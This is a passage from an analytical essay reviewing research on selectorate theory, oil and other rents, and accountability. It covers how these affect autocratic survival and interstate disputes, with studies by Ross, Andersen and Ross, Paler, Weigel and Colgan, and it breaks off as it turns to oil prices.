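Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that some of the theory's predictions come from peculiar modeling choices that its core assumptions do not justify. Using simpler models with the same core assumptions, they found that the theory does not clearly predict a democratic peace. It also does not clearly predict that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. Such leaders may instead provide club goods, such as a subsidy for all farmers, which benefit everyone in a group but nobody outside it.

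With that change, even a coalition of millions may have a biased view of a war if the governing party can direct the gains to its own voters while opposition voters supply more of the soldiers. Arena and Nicoletti still think the size of the winning coalition is important, and they want to revise the theory rather than abandon it.

### New autocrats and established ones

In the original theory, an autocrat's security comes from institutions, so it should be much the same in the first year as in the twentieth. Valenzuela Correa and Smith argue that security grows with time in office. New leaders do not know which of their supporters they like and trust. As they find out, they replace the others, and those who remain become surer of keeping their places and rewards.

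Suppose a leader needs a tenth of the selectorate as supporters and would trust only one person in ten. Each year, the leader identifies and replaces half of the untrusted people still in the coalition. In the model, a supporter has a 55 percent chance of surviving the leader's first year, but one who has lasted five years has an 89 percent chance of lasting another. The promise of future rewards is therefore worth much more to long-serving supporters, which gives them a stronger reason to defend the leader. The same happens in a democracy, but it matters less because private rewards are a small part of what supporters get.

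A leader's security in office changes how they see the risks of a dispute. Suppose leaders keep office if their result for the year, including luck, is above zero. Luck has a standard deviation of 1 in a quiet year. A dispute doubles this to 2 but leaves the average result unchanged.

| Leader | Average result | Chance of survival without a dispute | Chance of survival with a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
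| Likely to lose office | −1 | 16% | 31% |
| Moderately safe | 1 | 84% | 69% |
| Very safe | 4 | almost 100% | 98% |

A moderately safe leader, such as a typical democratic leader or a new autocrat, has good reason to avoid starting a dispute. A very safe leader can start one for private reasons, such as a grudge or a desire for glory, at little risk. A leader who is likely to lose office anyway benefits from the uncertainty a dispute creates. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection."

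Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested the argument on militarized interstate disputes involving 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. Democratic and autocratic leaders started disputes at similar rates when they came to office. The estimates imply that after ten years, an autocrat's odds of starting a dispute in a given month were roughly 40 percent higher than at the beginning, while a democratic leader's were about a quarter lower. The gap was wider for disputes that led to the use of force.

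This suggests that a small coalition does not make a leader much more aggressive until the leader has secure control of it. But the study used a standard democracy score to compare democracies with all other countries, so it does not isolate the effect of coalition size. Autocrats who last ten years may also have been bolder or more capable from the start. The pattern held when the study controlled for lasting differences between countries, but this does not account for differences between leaders of the same country.

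Some of the model's other predictions had less support. One is that established autocrats will also become more frequent targets, because they put less effort into defending their countries, but the evidence for this was weak. Approaching elections had no reliable effect on whether democratic leaders took part in disputes. This may be because elections make secure leaders more careful and desperate ones more reckless, and the study had no good way to tell them apart.

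### What happens to leaders who lose

Selectorate theory assumes that defeat threatens democratic leaders more than autocrats. In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found instead that losing a war shortened autocrats' time in office but had no clear effect on democratic leaders. If they are right, Saddam Hussein's survival after defeat was an exception.

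One possible reply is that democratic leaders avoid wars they might lose. If they lose only minor wars, or wars that other countries forced on them, voters may forgive them, and the records will understate the risk of removal for a leader who starts a reckless war and loses it. The findings are still a problem for the theory, which holds that the threat of removal makes those leaders careful.

Leaders also differ in what happens to them after they lose office. A defeated democratic leader usually retires, while an overthrown dictator may face exile, prison or death. Alexandre Debs and Goemans model this difference in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). In their model, leaders are more willing to make concessions to avoid war when the outcome of the dispute has little effect on their hold on office and when losing office would do them little harm.

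For example, suppose a concession to a rival would raise any leader's chance of losing office by 20 percentage points, but losing office is ten times as bad for a dictator as for a democratic leader. The expected harm from conceding is then ten times as large for the dictator, who might fight to avoid a concession that the democratic leader would accept.

Debs and Goemans therefore also expect democracies to be more peaceful. In their model, democratic leaders can compromise because they have relatively little to lose, whereas in selectorate theory they avoid risky wars because they have so much to lose.

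Valenzuela Correa and Smith's results suggest that a ruler who no longer had to fear removal by the public would start more disputes, while Debs and Goemans's model suggests that such a ruler would find it easier to make concessions. Both could be true in different situations, since a secure ruler is freer to threaten a neighbor whose territory they want and also to back down when threatened. Valenzuela Correa and Smith counted disputes, not wars, so their evidence does not show which effect would matter more for war.

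### Whether an elite can restrain a leader

A leader who does not need the public may still need a small group of powerful people. If that group dislikes risky wars, the country could remain fairly cautious even after voters can no longer restrain the leader. Weeks tested this idea in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) by comparing autocracies according to whether regime insiders can punish the leader and whether those insiders are civilians or military officers.

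In some civilian regimes, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, senior party officials can remove a leader who takes too many risks. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out in 1964, and their complaints included his gamble in putting missiles in Cuba. Weeks found that regimes of this kind were no more likely overall than democracies to start conflicts.

Military juntas can also remove their leaders, but Weeks argued that officers are more likely to see force as necessary and effective. Juntas were more conflict-prone in her data. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 and lost them within weeks. President Leopoldo Galtieri's fellow officers had supported the invasion, but they pushed him out days after the surrender because he had lost.

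Personal dictatorships have no group that can reliably remove the leader, and they too started more conflicts. Weeks argued that this is partly because people who seize and keep personal power tend to be unusually willing to use force. The higher rate of conflict may therefore reflect the leaders' character as well as the lack of constraints on them.

A small elite can be more cautious about war than its share of the spoils would suggest, as long as defeat would be disastrous for its members and they can stop the leader. This could reconcile selectorate theory with the peaceful party regimes, whose winning coalitions are small. In the earlier example of spoils worth 100, ten supporters would fight with a 9 percent chance of winning if each stood to lose 1 from defeat. If defeat might bring down the whole regime, so that each stood to lose 20, they would want at least a 67 percent chance.

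This restraint mainly protects the elite. Party officials might veto a war that could destroy the regime but approve one against a weak neighbor that would kill thousands of conscripts, especially if their own sons would not have to fight. The public would have reason to object to both wars. An elite is therefore a better substitute for the public in preventing wars that risk a major defeat than in preventing wars that mostly harm people outside the ruling group.

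Elite restraint may also be less durable, because a leader can replace a committee one member at a time but cannot replace an electorate. Established autocrats do roughly this in Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model. Members can protect themselves if they act together early, or if they control something the leader needs, such as a party organization or an army. A ruler who could rely on automated forces would need officers less and so have less reason to listen to them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that the source of a government's money helps determine whether leaders facing a possible revolution offer people more public goods or take away the freedoms they would need to organize.

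## What happens to accountability when revenue does not come from taxpayers

Accountability means that people can find out what their leaders do and reward or punish them for it. A public that cannot hold its leaders to account will struggle to keep them out of a war it opposes. Most research on how revenue affects accountability concerns domestic politics, especially in oil states.

### How rents could weaken accountability

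*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) drew on earlier case studies to explain how oil might keep rulers in power. The best-known explanation, from Beblawi, is that people who pay little or no tax demand less say in government. This is the reverse of the bargaining Tilly described in Europe.

The Middle Eastern evidence is mixed. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and remittances led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the region to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

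Rulers can also use oil money to buy support through jobs, subsidies and favors. Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule this way. This can work even if people still pay taxes. Some scholars add that rulers use the money to crowd out independent business groups and civic associations, which might otherwise organize opposition. These scholars disagree about whether rulers do so on purpose.

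A third possibility is that people in oil states want democracy as much as anyone else but face better-funded security forces. The Republic of Congo used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. Military spending does not guarantee that a ruler stays in power, however. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the military, and a revolution still overthrew him in 1979.

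The last explanation comes from modernization theory, which holds that economic growth leads to democracy because it educates people and moves them into skilled jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and gain bargaining power over elites. Oil takes few workers to produce, so it can make a country rich without these changes, even if no ruler is trying to prevent them.

If low taxes are the problem, a government that started taxing people again would face more demands, even if it kept its oil. But if the problem is a well-funded police force, new taxes might only give people another grievance they cannot safely express.

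### Ross's test

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a 0-to-10 scale of democracy. He examined whether countries that exported more oil and other fuels, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later. He accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country already was.

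A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale because of its oil. A country equally reliant on other minerals would lose 2.1 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs many people and the income usually goes to private producers first.

The effect was not limited to the Middle East, though it became about 40 percent smaller when Ross allowed for the general lack of democracy there and in sub-Saharan Africa. It was much stronger in poor countries. In Ross's estimates, a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

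Ross then added measures of each explanation to see whether they accounted for part of oil's effect.

| Explanation | What Ross measured | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes | Higher taxes went with more democracy; oil's effect shrank by 17% |
| Bought support | Government consumption as a share of GDP | More spending went with less democracy; oil's effect shrank by 7% |
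| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | Weak link with less democracy; oil's effect shrank by 6% |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labor force | Larger forces went with less democracy, but oil states did not have larger forces |
| Few skilled jobs | Employment in industry and services | Mostly linked to more democracy, but only weak evidence that oil affects it |
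| Low education | School and college enrollment | No clear effect on democracy |

Taxes account for more of oil's effect than the other measures do, but most of the effect remains unexplained. The link with taxes also faded when Ross looked at taxes from two or three years earlier, which suggests that people respond to a tax increase quickly or not at all.

Military spending is a poor measure of repression because a government may buy tanks to deter a neighbor, and several oil states have dangerous neighbors. The education result is also hard to interpret, because data on secondary schooling covered only 48 countries and Ross did not directly test whether governments that need few skilled workers spend less on schools. He suggested that oil states may pay for good schools and hospitals while their people still lack jobs that would give them bargaining power.

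Ross also reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. This is a serious weakness because it means much of his evidence came from differences between countries, and oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil.

### Two centuries of data or thirty years

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that differences between countries had misled earlier researchers. A country with a weak government and little industry may rely on oil because it has nothing else to sell, and it might have been a dictatorship even without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and looked at what happened within each country as its resource income rose and fell.

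Haber and Menaldo examined 53 resource-reliant countries. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a larger analysis of 163 countries, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no "resource curse", the supposed tendency of resource wealth to harm growth, democracy or peace.

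In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that most of those two centuries offer little evidence about oil. Mexico became the first country to produce at least $100 worth per person in a year in 1918. Only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

Governments also received much less of the oil money in earlier decades. Until the 1970s, a few international companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept most of the rents. Host governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that these takeovers raised governments' share of oil profits from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Rentier theory is about money that rulers control, so it gives little reason to expect a large effect before the takeovers.

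The table shows the yearly chance, in percent, that a country became a democracy. Andersen and Ross count a country as an oil producer if its annual output is worth more than $100 per person, or more than $500 under their stricter definition.

| Period | Non-producers ($100 cutoff) | Producers ($100 cutoff) | Non-producers ($500 cutoff) | Producers ($500 cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
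| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1980, producing oil made almost no difference to how often countries became democracies. Since then, other countries have become democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and almost five times as often as major producers.

Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil states only against their own past. Suppose oil states gain 10 points on a 100-point democracy scale over twenty years, while other countries gain 25. Someone who looks only at the oil states may conclude that oil did no harm, even though those states might have gained 25 points without it. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil states with resource-poor neighbors in some tests. Andersen and Ross repeated these tests, estimating oil's effect separately for the years after 1980. The effect became more negative in that period in all four versions, and the change was statistically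 significant in three.

The size of the effect is less certain. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change is dated to 1980, but by 4.7 points if dated to 1984. They estimate that after 1984, oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy within producing countries. They think these models understate the harm, because other studies suggest that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies.

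Andersen and Ross acknowledged that they could not prove nationalization caused the change, because they lacked reliable data on when each government gained control of its oil. The change also coincided with a wave of new democracies in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Their models control for how democratic a country's region is and for lasting differences between countries. But Eastern Europe became democratic largely because Soviet control ended, which had little to do with its lack of oil, and the Gulf monarchies experienced no comparable shock.

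Oil may help democracy in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbors, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that wealthy people in very unequal countries resist democracy because they fear that poor voters will tax them, and that they have less to fear if oil pays for public spending. Low taxes could therefore weaken wealthy people's resistance to democracy as well as other people's demand for it.

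In his review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross made a narrower claim than he had in 2001. He found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some types of corruption, but he no longer extended the claim to other minerals. On this view, oil makes a dictator harder to remove but does not necessarily turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

### When a ruler can afford to restrict freedom

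Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, explain why a ruler's source of income affects the choice between concessions and a crackdown. A free press, easy communication and the right to assemble help protesters find each other and help people do business, so a ruler who takes them away makes revolt less likely to succeed but also shrinks the economy.

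Suppose two governments each have revenue of 100, and a crackdown would reduce tax receipts by 10 percent. The first gets 90 from taxes and would lose 9. The second gets 10 from taxes and 90 from oil, so it would lose only 1. If better public services would calm the opposition at a cost of 5, the first government saves money by providing them and the second saves money by cracking down. Concessions may also cost a ruler more in the long run, because people who can organize freely can make further demands.

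Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested part of this argument by studying how long leaders stayed in office. Among leaders with small winning coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cut the risk of removal by about half. Extra oil income of the same size cut it by about 20 percent. Neither had a detectable effect on leaders with large coalitions. More protests, riots and strikes also raised the risk of removal for leaders with small coalitions in most tests, but not for leaders with large ones.

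The results for particular kinds of revenue are less solid. Neither oil nor foreign aid had a statistically significant effect when both were included. The tests also do not show how the money keeps leaders in power, because a leader who buys support will last longer too. Adding a measure of torture, killings and political imprisonment did not change the main result, and the measure itself had no clear effect on how long leaders stayed in office.

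### What people do when they pay

Countries that tax their people differ from oil states in many ways, so researchers have turned to experiments. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) studied 1,863 randomly chosen adults in Blora, a district in Java that gets most of its budget from the central government and natural resources. Canvassers visited the participants at home and used play boards and small sums of money to explain the district's finances.

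People in the tax group received 14,000 rupiah and gave up 4,000 as a simulated tax, while people in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah and paid nothing. Both groups therefore ended up with the same amount. The canvasser stressed to the tax group how much of the district's budget came from taxpayers, and to the windfall group how much came from the central government and natural resources. Both groups received equally clear explanations of the budget, since the tax group might otherwise have made more demands simply because they knew more.

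The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent. Paler found little evidence that this group was more willing to take part in politics. One measure was whether people would walk about ten minutes to mail a postcard that either asked for better government or expressed satisfaction. Across the whole sample, 78 percent mailed the card.

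Paler traced the difference to a feeling of ownership. People who believed taxes made up more of the budget felt more strongly that the money belonged to citizens. She also told a randomly chosen half of the participants how the district spent its money, including that only about 30 percent went to direct programs and services for citizens. The windfall group was less interested in seeking information about the government, but it was no more tolerant of waste once informed. If that holds more widely, newspapers and auditors could make up for some of the attention that windfalls discourage, provided the ruler lets them work.

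Other researchers used Paler's data and code to check eight of her claims and reproduced seven, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalog of replications. They checked only the calculations. The experiment measured reactions to one visit and a pretend tax, in a district where people could already vote.

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) reports a larger experiment that used a real tax. A campaign to collect property tax covered a random selection of the 356 neighborhoods in a large Congolese city, where most people had never been registered by the state or asked to pay a formal tax. In the taxed neighborhoods, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

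People in the taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a government town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. That is an increase of 31 percent, so participation must have risen from roughly 16 percent to 21 percent. Participating cost the average person the equivalent of a day's household income, and Weigel found that people in taxed neighborhoods spent 43 percent more than those elsewhere.

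Only about one in nine owners paid, so some of the extra participation may have come from people who were asked to pay and did not. A tax collector's visit could matter because it shows people that the government exists and wants something from them. People in the taxed neighborhoods also came to believe that the provincial government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater duty to provide public services. They may have participated because they now thought the government was worth talking to, rather than because they were angry about being taxed.

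Paler and Weigel disagree about participation, perhaps because the residents Weigel studied faced real collectors during a campaign, while Paler's participants had a single conversation. ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, cautions that the Congolese campaign was the first of its kind for many residents and that its effect may wear off as people get used to paying. Ross's finding that the link between taxes and democracy faded within a few years is some reason to take that possibility seriously.

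Lucy Martin's *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* argues that taxes also provoke people because they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain of the same size. A leader who steals taxes therefore angers them more than one who steals a grant. In Martin's experimental games in Uganda, a leader decided how much of a common fund to share with a citizen and how much to keep, and the citizen could give up some of their own money to punish a greedy leader. Citizens were more willing to do so when the fund came from a tax on money they had already received than when it came from an outside grant.

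*Owning It* (2022), by Brandon de la Cuesta, Martin and their co-authors, puts more weight on ownership. It uses experiments in Ghana and Uganda to argue that people demand more of leaders when they regard public money as theirs, and that they can feel this way about oil or aid as well as taxes. If so, a government funded by oil could still face demanding citizens, as long as they believed the oil belonged to them. Martin's explanation makes this less likely, because citizens never receive the oil money and so don't have to hand it over.

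In all these experiments, people could complain without much danger. None shows what taxpayers do when a complaint might put them in prison.

### What governments do with windfalls

Demands from taxpayers matter only if they change what governments do. Brazil is a good place to test whether they do, because its municipalities receive large federal transfers that depend partly on rules local politicians do not control. The transfers jump when a town's population crosses certain thresholds, so researchers can compare towns just above a threshold with nearly identical towns just below it.

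*The Political Resource Curse* (2013), by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, found that in towns with larger transfers, federal auditors uncovered more corruption, the mayor's challengers were less educated, and incumbents were more likely to win re-election. One explanation is that extra money lets a mayor steal more while still providing enough services to satisfy voters.

Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied towns that received income from oil. These towns reported spending much more on public services, but residents' living conditions improved less than one would expect from that spending, and on some measures hardly at all.

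Lucie Gadenne compared tax revenue with grants in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017). A federal program helped municipalities collect more of their own taxes, and they used the extra money to improve schools. Additional grants, which they could spend just as freely, produced no measurable improvement in local infrastructure. This supports the idea that governments serve taxpayers better, but municipalities chose when to join the program, and those that joined early may have had more capable officials.

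Towns may spend oil income differently from tax revenue for reasons other than weak accountability. Oil income can fall suddenly, while tax revenue is usually steadier, so a careful mayor may hesitate to hire teachers with oil money if the town might be unable to pay them in a few years.

Windfalls do not always lead to lower taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares Indonesian districts that began receiving resource revenue after a 1999 reform with districts just across the provincial border. The extra revenue raised spending but did not lower local taxes. If accountability weakened in those districts, lower taxes cannot be the reason, although people might still have watched their government less closely once their taxes made up a smaller share of the budget.

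The Brazilian and Indonesian studies covered local governments. Federal auditors could inspect a Brazilian mayor's accounts, and voters could elect someone else. A dictator who controls the national oil company usually faces neither check, so the damage could be much greater or happen in different ways.

### Norway, Botswana and Equatorial Guinea

Some countries have received large windfalls and remained democratic. In Ross's data, Norway's fuel exports were 13 percent of GDP in 1995, slightly more than Iran's share in 1983. Botswana relied more on minerals than any other country in his data, exporting nonfuel minerals worth 35 percent of GDP. Both have held competitive elections throughout. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang seized power in a coup in 1979, well before large-scale oil production began in the 1990s, and he remained president through the boom and the decline that followed.

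Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when companies found a major oil field in its waters in 1969. It had competing parties, independent courts and a tax system that already reached almost everyone. Its governments kept taxes high and put much of the oil money into a public fund. A guideline limits how much they withdraw each year. A prime minister who tried to spend the money on cronies would have faced people with the power to stop it. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that extra revenue does not protect leaders with large coalitions.

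Norway was also rich before it found oil, and Ross's estimates imply that oil does little harm in rich countries. Botswana is a useful case because it was one of the poorest countries when it became independent in 1966. It held its first national election in 1965, and prospectors found the first big diamond deposit in 1967. Its leaders inherited a tradition of public assemblies in which chiefs consulted their people. Early on, they moved mineral rights from individual tribes to the state, which gave regions less reason to fight over them.

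Botswana's record is less clear-cut than Norway's. One party governed from independence until 2024, and diamond money may have helped it stay in power by paying for roads, schools and public jobs. Voters removed it during a slump in diamond sales, which fits the argument that the money bought support, but the party also accepted defeat and left office.

When oil money arrived in Equatorial Guinea, a small ruling family already controlled the army and the courts, and nobody outside the family could insist on seeing the accounts. The income became a private resource that the family could spend without debate, whereas Norway's parliament could argue over how to use its country's oil revenue.

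These cases suggest that it matters whether people could already remove their leaders when the government stopped needing their taxes. If they could, the government still needs their votes. Otherwise, it may have lost one of its few reasons to listen to them. But three countries cannot settle the question, since they also differ in many other ways, including their neighbors and their colonial history.

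Venezuela shows that institutions established before an oil boom may not protect accountability indefinitely. The country became a democracy in 1958, before oil prices soared in the 1970s, and remained one for more than two decades afterward. Then Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, took control of the national oil company, used its income to fund popular social programs and reward supporters, and weakened the courts and the press that might have restrained him.

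## How the source of a state's income affects its wars

Oil states are the best available test of whether a state becomes more aggressive when its government can largely do without taxing its people. They have had many militarized interstate disputes. In March 2008, for example, with oil at about $100 a barrel, Hugo Chávez ordered tanks to Venezuela's border with Colombia just after Colombian forces raided a rebel camp in Ecuador. The crisis ended within days without fighting between the two countries, but researchers would still count it as a militarized interstate dispute.

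The source of a state's income also affects what it can gain by fighting. A ruler who depends on oil or farmland can get richer by seizing more of it, but if a government depends on the output of skilled workers, the workers it conquers may produce much less than they did before.

### How often oil states start disputes

*Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) compared 31 petrostates, countries that earn at least 10 percent of their GDP from net oil exports, with other countries between 1945 and 2001. Petrostates averaged 0.69 disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other states. They were the aggressor 94 percent more often and the defender 30 percent more often. The aggressor is the state that wanted to change the existing situation by force, even if the other side fired first.

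These figures all count disputes, not wars, and the two are easily confused. For example, in *Why Are Oil Producing States Prone To War?*, a summary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Levi reported that petrostates were 94 percent more likely to start wars, which the data do not show.

An average can also hide a few extreme cases. Colgan thought most of the aggression came from revolutionary governments. He counted a government as revolutionary if its leader came to power through armed force or mass protest and then made major changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, the role of religion and the status of women. Foreign policy was not one of the seven, so a government could not qualify just by attacking its neighbors. Of 1,076 governments, 84 met the definition.

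The table gives his estimates for a typical state, with average population, income, level of democracy and number of borders.

| Type of state | Disputes started per year | 95 percent confidence interval | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oil, no revolution | 0.11 | 0.09–0.13 | 9 years |
| Oil, no revolution | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 | 11 years |
| Revolution, no oil | 0.16 | 0.13–0.21 | 6 years |
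| Oil and revolution | 0.39 | 0.22–0.67 | 2½ years |

Among governments that were not revolutionary, oil made no clear difference to the number of disputes. A revolution added 0.05 disputes a year in a state without oil and 0.30 in a state with it. If these estimates are right, no longer needing taxpayers does not by itself make a government more aggressive, but oil money lets an aggressive leader do much more harm.

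Colgan found little sign that oil also affected war by bringing revolutionaries to power. Among developing countries, petrostates had revolutionary governments in 15.8 percent of years, and other states in 15.6 percent.

Colgan's later book, *Petro-Aggression* (2013), adds that petrostates had about as many conflicts as other states until around 1970. They began to have more around the time governments took control of their oil from foreign companies, which is when Andersen and Ross think oil began to protect dictators. This timing fits the idea that oil money matters once rulers can spend it. However, Muammar Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Ayatollah Khomeini all came to power between 1969 and 1979, so the timing could also reflect the arrival of three unusually aggressive governments.

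### How oil affects a leader's choices

Oil revenue usually goes straight to the central government, so a leader can use it to buy support and survive an unpopular or failed war. Colgan found no evidence that any petrostate leader ever lost power at home because of a foreign adventure. Saddam Hussein stayed in office after an eight-year war with Iran that gained him almost nothing, and again after his defeat in Kuwait. Khomeini faced opposition at home when he rejected Iraq's offer to settle in 1982, but he isolated his critics and fought for six more years.

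Selectorate theory would explain these cases without reference to oil, since both men needed the support of only a small group. Colgan's estimates adjust for how democratic each country was, which helps separate the two explanations, but they do not adjust for the size of the winning coalition.

Oil money also buys weapons, and petrostates spend a larger share of GDP on their armed forces than other states. It can pay for recruits too, as in Russia, which has offered large bonuses to volunteers for its war in Ukraine.

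Revolutionary leaders are more willing to use these advantages. Cautious people rarely lead successful revolutions, and leaders who win power this way have learned that force can work. They also tend to destroy the institutions and remove the rivals that might have restrained them. A petrostate without a revolutionary government may have the money for a war, but its leader is less likely to want one and may have colleagues who can prevent it.

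Oil also gives governments reasons to keep the peace. War can interrupt the exports that fund the state. Rich exporters hold large assets abroad that other countries can seize or freeze; the United States froze Iran's during the embassy hostage crisis. Buyers who worry about supply may switch to other fuels for good, as Western countries did when they largely stopped burning oil for electricity after the 1970s. Venezuela's Hugo Chávez often threatened to cut off oil to the United States but never did.

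An oil state therefore depends less on its citizens and more on its customers. Those customers care about wars that threaten their supplies, but they have much less reason to object to a war like Libya's in Chad, which was far from any tanker route.

### Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia

Gaddafi overthrew Libya's king in 1969 and remade the country's political system. His government fought four border wars with Chad, clashed with Uganda, Sudan and the United States, and supported insurgents or terrorists in at least thirty countries. Many Libyans opposed this foreign policy, but he stayed in power for four decades, until an uprising with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. Iraq under Saddam Hussein invaded two neighbors in ten years.

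Saudi Arabia had more oil than either country. Its people paid very little tax and had no vote in national elections, and its government bought large quantities of advanced weapons. Yet Colgan lists it with Indonesia and Nigeria as petrostates whose dealings with other countries were relatively peaceful over the half-century before he wrote. This suggests that freedom from taxpayers is not enough to make a state aggressive.

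The Saudi royal family had ruled since the kingdom's founding in 1932 and had much to lose. Senior princes shared in major decisions, much like the party officials who restrained Soviet leaders. The family often paid others to fight and lent Iraq billions of dollars for the war with Iran. It also relied on American protection, which may explain its caution as much as the absence of a revolution does.

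Saudi Arabia became less cautious in March 2015, when it began bombing Yemen. King Salman had taken the throne two months earlier and made his son Mohammed, then about 29, minister of defense. Mohammed later pushed aside the older princes who might have restrained him. Saudi Arabia had not had a revolution, which suggests that Colgan's theory may be too narrow and that the danger may come from any bold leader with plenty of money and nobody to stop him.

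Russia fits the theory badly for a different reason. Boris Yeltsin's government was revolutionary but not markedly more aggressive than the Soviet Union had been. Colgan argues that this revolution spread power out, whereas most revolutions concentrate it, and that it rejected a regime already hostile to the West. His explanation is reasonable, but he offered it after seeing the result, and explaining exceptions this way makes the theory harder to disprove.

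Reason's *Are We Past 'Peak Petrostate'?* describes a similar argument by Emma Ashford, who thinks oil loosens the constraints on making war but affects different kinds of oil producers differently.

### How much depends on one war

Few governments have combined oil with revolution, so a single war can strongly affect the results. Jang and Smith (2021), in *Pax Petrolica?*, argue that the Iran–Iraq War alone produced the apparent link between oil and aggression. They conclude from their own data and two earlier data sets that oil is, if anything, associated with peace.

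Colgan's reply, *Oil and War* (2021), identifies the test behind Jang and Smith's central claim. They added a dummy variable for Iran and Iraq in each year from 1980 to 1988 (18 country-years), which let the statistical model estimate those observations separately. With that variable included, governments that combined oil and revolution no longer started significantly more disputes than others.

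Those 18 country-years make up at most about a seventh of the 125 in which a revolutionary government ruled a petrostate, but a hypothetical example shows how they could still raise the overall dispute rate so much. If these governments had started 40 disputes in the 125 country-years, 20 of them in the 18 war years, the overall rate would be 0.32 disputes per country-year. Without the war years, it would be 0.19, not far above Colgan's estimate for revolutionary governments that had no oil.

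One long war can also produce many disputes. In the Tanker War, Iran and Iraq both attacked other countries' ships, and a data set may record several of these clashes separately. A statistical model may then treat the consequences of one decision to fight as many independent decisions.

Colgan's original article had dealt with part of this problem. His result held when he marked the Tanker War separately, and when he removed important countries, including Iraq and Iran, one at a time. But removing only Iraq or only Iran leaves the other country's war years in the data.

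Jang and Smith's marker sets aside the war, and with it some of the best evidence for Colgan's theory, which is meant to explain why governments like Saddam Hussein's start such wars and governments like Khomeini's prolong them. After the exchange, Colgan's theory remains a plausible account of how a few governments behaved, but the case for a general rule is weaker. In a book quoted in H-Diplo's *RJISSF Roundtable 16-5* (2024), Benjamin Smith and David Waldner object more broadly that researchers mistook a few historically unusual Middle Eastern cases for a worldwide pattern.

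The dispute records are also open to doubt. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that many entries in the standard list of disputes contained no government threat or demand. Some were accidents or the unauthorized acts of local commanders. A country with a large navy on a busy shipping route could collect many such entries without being more willing to go to war. Colgan's result held when he counted only disputes in which a state used force, but that category still includes minor acts.

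De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie found that oil exporters start slightly more low-level disputes but experience fewer wars. They point out that major powers have an interest in deterring attacks that would disrupt the supply of oil. An exporter may therefore feel safe enough to provoke its neighbors while outside powers keep the disputes from becoming wars.

Colgan gives a much larger figure in another article, connecting between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973 to oil. But this figure covers eight ways in which oil can contribute to wars, including oil money for foreign rebels and civil wars that spread across borders, so it does not measure how many wars happened because oil had freed a leader from depending on the public.

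Colgan and his critics disagree about revolutionary governments, but neither side finds that oil by itself makes states start more disputes. That counts against the simplest claim about dependence, that a government will fight more if it needs its people less, but it is weaker evidence about governments that might stop needing taxpayers for some other reason. Oil states have reasons to be cautious because they need open sea lanes, foreign buyers and often a powerful protector. A government that earned its income at home with few workers might not have those reasons.

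### High prices and low prices

When the price of oil rises, an exporting government gets more money without asking its people for any of it. If that money makes leaders bolder, oil states should start more disputes when prices are high.

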